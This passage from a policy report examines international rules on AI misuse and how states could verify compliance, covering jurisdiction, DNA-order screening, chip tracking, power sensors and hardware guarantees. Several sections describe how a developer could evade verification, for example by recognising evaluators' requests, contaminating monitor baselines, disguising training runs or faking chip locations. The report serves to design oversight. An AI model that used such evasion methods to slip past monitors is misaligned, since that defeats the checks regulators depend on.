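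The payment details lead to the man in A. He typed his instructions there and the damage happened in C, so both countries can probably treat the crime as committed on their territory. Either can prosecute him, and under the convention they should consult each other. C has the victims and most of the witnesses, which makes it the better place for a trial. If A refuses to extradite him only because he is its citizen, A must be able to try him itself. C should also be able to prosecute if he attacked from a ship or a fourth country, but under the convention each state decides whether an attack on its nationals abroad is enough to give it jurisdiction. A baseline could make jurisdiction compulsory wherever the substantial harm occurs.

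The company had 19 days between the warning and the attack. It probably isn't liable under the convention alone, because it didn't mean to help, but under the four conditions it would have to compensate the hospital unless it could show that closing the account wouldn't have stopped him. He might have opened another account the same afternoon, and the court would have to decide how much closing the first would have delayed him.

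### Checks outside the AI model

A baseline on use can cover sellers as well as people who use AI. Some crimes require things that no model can supply, and their sellers can check who is buying. For biological weapons, the most promising place for such checks is the sale of synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order for laboratories.

To screen such an order, the company uses software to compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. It also checks the customer, for example by confirming that a university laboratory exists and has a reason to work with the organism. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may refuse it or call the authorities. The screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a hosted model, an open-weight one, a journal or a colleague.

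Many of the largest suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, but a malicious customer can look for one that doesn't. If suppliers with 80% of the market screen, his chance of detection is therefore much lower than 80%. Extending screening to every supplier would add far more protection than improving it at companies that already screen, which makes screening an unusually good subject for an international minimum.

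States could require every DNA supplier that sells from or into their territory to screen orders, keep records and report orders it refuses as suspicious to a shared contact point. Reporting matters if a buyer splits an order among several companies. The rule should also cover machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves, since buyers could otherwise avoid the suppliers. States would also have to add the relevant sequences and machines to the lists on which Resolution 1540's export controls depend.

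Screening can delay vaccine researchers, who have good reasons to order alarming sequences. AI design tools may produce a dangerous protein that doesn't closely resemble any known one, so software that only looks for similarity will gradually become less reliable. Screeners will need tools that predict what a sequence does, and the list of what they look for has to remain partly secret. Even then, screening won't stop a state laboratory or an insider who already has the organism.

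### The Red Lines call

In September 2025 more than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel prize winners, asked governments to prohibit certain uses of AI and certain behavior by AI systems. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* demands an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached one by early December.

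The call doesn't specify the prohibitions, which made it easier for so many people to sign. Its organisers suggested examples separately. Some limit what people do and others limit how a system behaves, and some are much more precise than others.

| Suggested prohibition | Is it precise enough to enforce? |
|---|---|
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Yes. Courts already apply similar definitions, and an investigator can examine the image. |
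| AI control of nuclear launches | Fairly clear in wording, but outsiders can't inspect the command system. |
| Design of biological weapons | Clear for users, who have a purpose. A rule for models needs a test, because a vaccine researcher may ask the same question. |
| Systems that copy themselves without permission | Yes for a laboratory test, less so in ordinary computing, where copying is routine. |
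| Impersonation | Only if it excludes parody and actors who agree to the use of their voice. |
| Social scoring | Only with a definition that separates it from, say, a bank's credit score. |
| Mass surveillance | No. "Mass" could mean a shopping centre or a country. |
| Autonomous weapons | Not until states agree how much human control is enough. |

A prohibition can be clear even if no one can verify compliance. The rule about nuclear launches is an example, and it may still be worth having because officers who know the rule might refuse to break it. The vaguer suggestions could be made more specific. "No mass surveillance" could become a ban on using automated analysis to choose people for detention without individual evidence and a court's approval. That ban would cover the lists of suspects in Xinjiang, and a lawyer could tell whether a particular police order broke it. It would leave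 out a lot of surveillance that many people would object to, but governments could add other practices later.

### What states allow themselves

Governments readily outlaw what criminals do with AI but are much slower to limit their own use. Existing law contains the same difference. Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw weapons only for non-state actors. The UN convention criminalizes access "without right", and a police force acting under its own country's law will usually claim that right.

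Surveillance is therefore mainly a matter for human rights law, which already forbids arbitrary interference with privacy but rarely addresses particular technologies. The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, but it doesn't cover national security. A baseline could forbid a few practices, with no exemption for security agencies. Fewer states would join, but a rule that exempted these agencies would have little effect, because they do most of the surveillance.

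Rice and Lindsey Curtet count agreement that international law applies to computers and networks among the achievements of two decades of diplomacy on cyber operations, and list weak enforcement and accountability among its failings. States would probably ignore a ban on spying on other governments because the practice is so common. A rule about targets has better prospects. States could promise not to release autonomous agents against hospitals, water systems or other civilian services, and to keep the ability to stop any agent they use.

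Armed forces have resisted even non-binding limits. In February 2026, more than 80 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Its declaration asked states to keep people responsible for AI-driven weapons, maintain clear chains of command and be open about oversight where possible. Only 35 signed, and the United States and China did not, according to *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian Gamereactor article based on a Reuters report. Officials said a country that restrains itself may fall behind rivals that don't.

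Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision, have been under discussion for more than a decade. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The following month, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to open negotiations there. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

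CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement, while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The day before, Bessent had said that Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. The American position in Geneva suggests that the United States prefers a principle it can interpret itself to a treaty.

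States behave this way because a government that outlaws a gang's weapon becomes safer and gives up nothing. If it outlaws its own weapon, it gives up something useful, and it gains only if its rivals do the same and it can tell that they have. Its generals and spies, unlike the gang, also have a say in the decision. *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, an article by ETV Bharat (2026), gives an example of what governments find easier to support. All five major nuclear powers have funded a UN research centre on AI and security. Its new projects include voluntary guidelines for industry and work on misuse by armed groups.

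The biological and chemical weapons conventions show that states can ban their own weapons. These weapons may have been easier to give up because they are unpredictable and most armies had better alternatives, whereas nearly every army wants AI that finds targets faster. This is a reason to start by banning the uses that offer the least military advantage, such as attacking hospitals or launching nuclear weapons without a human decision, and to expect slower progress on drones.

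### Censorship and security research

A government could use a vague crime of "misusing AI" to silence critics. Governments have already used cybercrime laws this way. In 2020 a Philippine court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of "cyber libel", and the authorities in Tunisia and Jordan have used similar laws against people for what they wrote online, according to Truthout's *UN Cybercrime Treaty Could Facilitate Government Repression*. Ressa still sees a need for rules on technology, and she later announced the Red Lines call at the UN.

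China's proposed offence of spreading false information with AI shows the danger, because someone has to decide what is false, and in many countries that would be an official embarrassed by the information. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* explains why this differs from ordinary cybercrime. Hacking laws protect computers and data, whereas content offences depend on national ideas of extremism or unlawful speech, which vary enormously.

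False information can do serious damage, and the law should prohibit some of it, but the definition of the offence can usually include the damage. Fraud, for example, requires a loss of property. A law against deceiving voters could cover a cloned voice that gives them the wrong polling day without covering a false claim about a minister's record. If a legislature can't describe the harm a statement must cause, it probably shouldn't make the statement a crime.

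The UN convention gives human rights some protection. None of its provisions permits the suppression of rights such as free expression, and it requires investigative powers to be proportionate. Negotiators kept these clauses after a long dispute. China and Iraq argued that human rights shouldn't obstruct cooperation against crime, while Canada and New Zealand were among the states that wanted explicit references to rights, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*. EFF, an American digital rights group, had wanted negotiators to exclude from the treaty any activities that human rights law protects.

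The convention's main weakness is the range of crimes it covers. States must make its investigative powers available for electronic evidence of any crime, including acts that are crimes only under their own law. The convention also defines a "serious crime" as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so a government could turn insulting the president into a serious crime by raising the maximum sentence to four years.

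A baseline on AI misuse could avoid this by setting a closed list of offences, each tied to a defined harm, and limiting its evidence-sharing powers to them. An independent court should approve access to anyone's conversations with a model, since these can be very private. States should also keep the usual right to refuse help when the act isn't a crime under their own law or when a request seems to target someone for their politics. These limits would sometimes slow an honest investigation, but preserving the evidence first, as in the hospital case, makes that delay less harmful.

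Security researchers need specific protection because much of their work looks like an attack. CircleID (2024) and The Record's *Latest UN Cybercrime Treaty draft a ‘significant step in the wrong direction’* reported fears that earlier drafts of the UN cybercrime convention would criminalise such research. The final text exempts people who make or possess attack tools for authorised testing. It has no matching exemption for accessing a system, although states may choose to punish only those who had a dishonest purpose. A researcher who finds a way into a hospital's network without having asked permission could therefore be breaking the law in some countries but not in others.

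A common exemption could protect anyone who looks for a flaw in good faith, goes no further than needed to confirm it, keeps no private data and promptly tells the owner. It should also cover people who test whether an AI model's safeguards can be broken, since they have to ask for the same answers a criminal would want. A researcher who demanded money to keep quiet about a flaw, or sold it to a gang, would lose the protection.

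## Verification, enforcement and states that stay outside

A government that makes its own developers wait for test results will want to know whether rival governments do the same. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Some rules are much easier to verify than others. Anyone can read a foreign criminal code or download an open-weight model, but finding out what a company trained last month usually requires access to its data centre or to someone who works there.

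| Rule | What an outsider can observe | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Notify governments of large training runs | Big data centres, power use, chip sales | What the chips are computing |
| Have models evaluated before release | The evaluator's report | Whether the developer released the version it had tested |
| Keep safeguards on a hosted model | How the public service answers test requests | Versions for staff, armed forces or selected customers |
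| Withhold weights above an agreed level of danger | The published files, which anyone can test | Weights passed on privately |
| Report serious incidents | Harm that a victim notices | Incidents that appear only in the developer's records |
| Outlaw and prosecute misuse | Laws, trials and replies to requests for evidence | Offences that the police ignore |
| Avoid named forms of repression | Procurement documents, leaks, victims' testimony | Most of what security agencies do |

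Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest developer might recognise a tester's requests and falsify the results.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They count chips because electricity has too many other uses, and code and data take up too little space to track. Each developer would declare its large groups of chips and what it did with them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

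1. The developer did the work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. The developer has no other large group of chips.

Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three, but only a 20% chance of finding hidden chips. A rational cheater would hide chips, so the actual chance of detection would be about 20%.

The proposal has six layers of evidence, and each could in principle cover all four points. The first three use devices and the last three rely on people.

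| Layer | What goes in | What it could prove | Secrets at risk | How ready it is | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that the chip makes of its own work | Which code and data produced a model | Weights and code, if the encryption fails | Parts exist but are probably not secure enough | Someone defeats the chip's security |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | That the traffic fits the declared work | Weights and training data | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The taps miss some traffic or can't read it |
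| Sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus repeats of some declared work | That declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Weights and data, during the repeats | Technical problems remain | Small breaches disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Any breach that staff know about | Whatever else they reveal | Available now | The cheat uses a small, loyal team |
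| Interviews | Staff's answers to agreed questions | Any breach that staff know about | Trade secrets, if questions stray | Available now | Staff lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Potentially any breach | Potentially anything | In use now | The cheat has good counterintelligence |

Inspectors need a way to examine a company's most valuable secrets without taking them. One solution is a jointly guarded group of computers. The inspecting country supplies and runs the machines, the inspected country controls what leaves the building, and only a short result such as "pass" comes out. AISI has piloted something simpler with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests.

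Those features probably would not withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The layers that rely on people are less precise but don't need new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one would report it would be 95%. With a team of ten, it would be just under 10%. These figures are only a rough guide because real colleagues influence one another. Still, they suggest that reporting will become a weaker safeguard as AI takes over more of the engineering, with fewer people involved. Rewards could help in the meantime. In May 2026 the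 US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would start by tracking chips from the factory to establish where they are, instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread one training run over many buildings.

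The low-technology method is to send inspectors to count chips and install cameras. It could start immediately and would show that the declared chips are present, but the inspectors would see inside the building and could be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. It alleges that they set out dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines already smuggled to China, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore read the labels and also test that the equipment works. Alternatively, an inspector could pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby embassy.

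The high-technology method uses the chip itself to verify its location. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because networks add delays. The owner reveals only a rough location. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the reference computers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. But someone who extracts a chip's key or gains control of a reference computer can falsify the result, and the method doesn't work while a chip is in a crate.

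Nvidia's location tool is now in commercial use and covers more than 100,000 processors. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those processors are about half a per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported American chips. It was close to becoming law in early December, when the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the measure would show where a diverted chip was but could not switch it off.

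Tracking new chips doesn't locate those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, but that about a million chips could still be unaccounted for. To train a frontier model with these, someone would have to gather many of them in one place or link them.

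Satellite images can help to find large data centres. One with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In a study by Koopmanschap and Barten, software found every data centre above that size in satellite images and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000-chip limit comes from this single study, which used public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed one with 100,000 chips.

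### Checking what the chips do

Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for chip-hours to verify that known chips aren't being used for a forbidden training run. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its owner proves how 7 million of them were used, 200,000 are unexplained. At that rate, a forbidden run that needs 7 million chip-hours would take 35 months to complete in secret. But 35 such data centres working together could complete it in one month, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across a whole country.

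The owner might prove what the chips did by repeating a sample of the work on jointly guarded computers, but a security failure there would reveal the owner's code and model weights. A less intrusive method is to slow down the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside, which would be enough to send text to users but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. This method requires physical access but not access to the code, and Scher and Thiergart think it requires only minor changes to existing equipment. It would become less effective if developers learned to train models over slow connections.

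Their third goal is to establish that an evaluation is authentic. A chip can compute a short fingerprint of a model's weights during the test and again when the model is in service. If the fingerprints match, the developer is running the model it submitted. This check could prevent a developer from submitting a harmless substitute, and it doesn't require the developer to reveal the weights. However, a poor test would still be uninformative, and existing chips may not be secure enough for this method.

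Most of the verification methods in the report need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments that badly wanted an agreement could therefore start with inspectors and cameras. But governments that distrust each other enough to need verification may be the least willing to let inspectors in.

**Chips that enforce rules**

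A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a second processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. It receives the chip's instructions and data, and could prove that the chip stayed within a limit or stop it from exceeding that limit. Secrets would stay inside the case unless someone broke in, and the case could then disable the chip.

Each side would worry that the other had built a hidden weakness into the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival countries could design the device together and justify every choice, or each supply a processor and have the device lock if the two processors disagree. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices,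 but only a 0.1% chance of finding a single compromised device. That might be enough to prevent a large secret training run, which needs many chips. It is much less reassuring about theft, because a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a model.

FlexHEGs are still mostly a proposal. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for its calculations and data transfers, but cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms.

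**The trials of 2026**

Work on sensors has progressed more visibly. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned to recognize permitted work (idling and running a finished model) and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 scored episodes in which Kimpson hid training among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

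Two other trials in 2026 instead used examples to teach software to recognise AI training. The software was right 97 or 98% of the time in ordinary conditions, but detection fell to 43% against one disguise it hadn't seen. Kimpson's method doesn't need examples of disguises, an advantage when inspectors can't predict what a cheat will do.

The monitor needs a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. If the operator contaminates that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising an alarm, and inspectors may not realise that it is failing. The trial also used only one chip and a tiny model, and nobody tailored the disguises to the detector. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, and inspectors could combine signals from many chips,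 but the monitor needs testing in a full data centre before a treaty depends on it.

### What nobody can see

All these methods depend on scale. Someone running a downloaded model on a few ordinary computers doesn't need a large building, an unusual power supply or hundreds of colleagues. Baker and colleagues don't cover small-scale use, partly because monitoring it would mean intruding on people's own computers. Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power.

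Technical verification can help enforce rules on training and on large hosted services, but it can do very little about someone committing fraud from a laptop. National police and courts have to handle those cases, starting from a victim, a payment or a tip. Other governments can check whether a country has outlawed such fraud, trained investigators and brought cases, though they can't count the frauds that go undetected.

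Reviewers could also test how well the system works. In the hospital example, country C needed country B to preserve an AI company's records within four days. Reviewers could send B a practice request and time its response. A low number of prosecutions would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that there was little crime or that nobody was investigating it.

### Inspection, peer review and market access

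**The nuclear inspectorate**

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution proposed in the Call for Control to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to A News. Under the IAEA's system, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, install cameras and look for signs of undeclared work. The agency refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, rather than punishing anyone itself.

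The comparison works best for chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and is weaker for models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. Unlike a stock of uranium, a model can become more dangerous after inspection because someone has found a better way to use it, and a thief can copy it without removing anything.

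The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept much less. An AI inspectorate would need to inspect the United States and China most closely, and both can veto action in the Security Council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent is perhaps START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The two sides inspected each other, and each could respond to cheating by abandoning its own limits. Under a similar AI agreement, other countries would rely on the United States and China to monitor each other, and would have little protection if both wanted to relax the rules.

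Even the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s, partly because its inspectors concentrated on individual facilities. The agency now considers a wide range of information about each state. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would probably miss secret work elsewhere for the same reason.

**Peer review and listing**

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering. Its recommendations aren't a treaty. Experts from other countries review whether a state has the right laws and whether they work, and the FATF publishes lists of states with serious failings. Banks then check customers and payments from those states more closely, so a listing can be expensive even without a court order.

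This model suits rules on use, because reviewers don't need to inspect anyone's computers. They could ask whether a country has outlawed the agreed offences, how quickly it preserves evidence and whether its DNA suppliers screen their orders. Small states could take part, and reviewers could combine criticism with offers of help, as under Resolution 1540.

Listing a country would work less well against AI misuse than it does against money laundering. A money launderer eventually needs a bank, and most banks need other banks abroad. AI companies could apply stricter identity checks to customers from a listed country, but these wouldn't affect a criminal there who had downloaded a model. They would fall mainly on honest users, many of them in poor countries. Powerful states may also escape listing because few governments want to offend them. Some governments have used laws against terrorist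 financing to harass charities, so reviewers would have to mark a country down for abusing its AI laws as well as for failing to pass them.

**Market access**

President Macron's proposal to make market access conditional on the Paris Call's principles would give companies a direct reason to comply. A developer that earns $4 billion a year in the countries that require the rules will almost certainly obey them if doing so costs $50 million a year. Customs officers or regulators can enforce the rule at home without inspecting a foreign data centre.

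The principles of the Paris Call are currently too general to serve as a condition of market access. A regulator can't fairly exclude a product for failing to "strengthen oversight", so the condition would have to be specific, such as a recognised evaluation. Otherwise exporters could reasonably suspect protectionism and challenge the condition under trade law. Market access also gives no leverage over a developer that sells nothing in those countries or gives its model away.

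The countries imposing the condition may also need the product more than the seller needs their business. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with an American order barring foreign nationals from using them. The United States could therefore cut off Europe faster than Europe could find a substitute. Macron's threat would be more credible if many large markets made it together.

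| Model | Rules it suits | Pressure on a state or company that breaks them | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Large training runs and data centres | Referral to other states | Models are easy to copy, and the main states to inspect have vetoes |
| FATF | Criminal law and checks on sellers | Public listing and more cautious business partners | Criminals can use downloaded models without foreign partners |
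| Market access | Evaluation and safeguards for products on sale | Loss of customers | No hold on free models or on companies that sell elsewhere |

### How quickly enforcement has to work

Enforcement also has to come before a country passes the agreed limit. Suppose a country has agreed to pause but starts a secret project that would take 12 months to pass the limit, and other countries need four months to notice. They have eight months to respond. If the country's computing power doubles before the project starts, the project takes six months and leaves them two. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem mathematically for two rival countries. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides for just under 19 months. The number depends on Gan's assumptions, but growth in computing power does seem to limit how long a pause can last. A long pause would need either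 detection that gets faster over time or limits on that growth.

Fast responses increase the risk of punishing the innocent. For an ambiguous finding, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation or closer monitoring, and only later a temporary shutdown of the chips involved or partial penalties. For serious breaches, they list sanctions, export controls and, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks. States would need to agree on deadlines for each step, because a government with something to hide will delay its answers as long as it can.

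### The holdout problem

A holdout is a state or developer that stays outside an agreement or doesn't apply it. The invented figures from the simple model of misuse show how much a holdout can matter. Of 1,000 people with a motive, one succeeds without AI and six succeed if everyone has AI help. Safeguards that deny help to 900 of them reduce the number who succeed from six to 1.5.

Now suppose that half of the 900 find an equally capable model from a holdout. With the 100 who evaded the safeguards, 550 people have AI help and 450 don't:

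**(550 × 20% × 3%) + (450 × 10% × 1%) = 3.75 expected successes**

| Share of those denied help who find an unregulated model | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.95 |
| 25% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 3.75 |
| All | 6 |

The result of this calculation doesn't depend on how many countries stay outside the rules on development. A hundred countries without a capable developer could stay outside without changing the share, but a single company could push it towards 100% by publishing a frontier model's weights. The participation of the United States and China therefore matters far more to an agreement on development than that of the next fifty countries.

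In this example, acting before everyone agrees is still better than waiting. Even with the large leak, safeguards prevent 2.25 of the six successes. If the figures are yearly and a universal agreement takes five years to negotiate, there would be 30 successes in that time if the leading states wait, and 18.75 if they act at once.

The best argument for waiting is that early action could make a universal agreement less likely, because holdouts would win customers from the regulated companies and then have something to lose by joining. If waiting brought everyone in after three years, while acting first meant that the holdouts never joined, the two policies would produce the same total, 22.5, after six years, and waiting would be better from then on. But there isn't much sign that waiting would bring the holdouts in.

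Early members can also try to make holdouts' models less useful to criminals. If the unregulated model in the example raised a user's chance of success to 2% instead of 3%, the total would be 2.85 instead of 3.75. Protecting weights from theft, detecting distillation and controlling chip exports all help keep those models behind, though the export controls add to China's distrust.

Members could also offer holdouts benefits for joining. In June 2026 the G7 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models for cyber defence, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. If access depended on having adequate rules, a country that joined would gain better protection for its hospitals and banks. The offer would probably appeal more to countries without strong AI developers than to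 China.

Rules on use, by contrast, need as many members as possible, because even a small state without an AI industry can become a haven for a gang. The duties therefore need to be fairly simple, and states that can't yet carry them out need help.

### Which legal form, and how to keep it current

States could choose between a framework convention, a detailed treaty and matching national laws.

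| Form | What states agree first | How they update it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | General duties, with details left to later protocols | New protocols, each of which needs ratification | Years may pass before the duties become specific |
| Detailed treaty | Thresholds, inspections and penalties together | Formal amendments, unless a technical body can change some parts | Slow to negotiate, and may be outdated when it takes effect |
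| Matching national laws | A shared text that each state enacts for itself | Each legislature or regulator changes its own law | Laws drift apart, and a new government can repeal them |

The ozone agreements are the most encouraging precedent for a framework. States adopted a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, with specific limits, two years later. The protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new ratification. The climate agreements moved more slowly, with a convention in 1992 and a first protocol that took effect in 2005. That timetable would be too slow for frontier AI. An AI framework would need a definite date for its first protocol, since governments might otherwise stop at the general promise.

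A detailed treaty makes most sense for large training runs, where neither the United States nor China is likely to restrain itself without specific commitments from the other. It could begin with just those two countries. But even treaties with a special procedure for technical changes can be slow to update. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members change its lists of chemicals without amending the main text. After the attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members did not add that family of chemicals until November 2019. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. An open-weight model can catch up with the frontier several times in that period.

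For AI, the main text should therefore contain the duties to evaluate models, protect weights and report incidents, and an annex should contain the numbers for a technical body to revise. Negotiators could also make some changes automatic. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as in the earlier example, the notification threshold could fall by the same factor unless the technical body voted to keep it. That would prevent a deadlock from weakening the rule, but it could subject many harmless models to notification. Some parliaments will object to obligations that grow without their consent, so a state might need a short period in which to object and publish its reasons.

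Matching national laws are the quickest to start because no state has to wait for another, and governments could build on existing European and American rules on incident reports. Governments would then need regular peer reviews, perhaps yearly, to catch laws that had diverged or that nobody was enforcing.

These forms of agreement can be combined. The leading states could start with matching laws on evaluation and reporting, and a wider group could adopt a framework convention on criminal offences, evidence and help for poorer countries. The United States and China could separately negotiate limits on large training runs, once engineers have tested the sensors and other devices on full data centres. Three agreements would be harder to keep consistent than one, and a state might join only the parts that place no burden on it. But a single treaty covering everything could not be concluded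 until the slowest negotiation finished, and frauds and intrusions would continue in the meantime.
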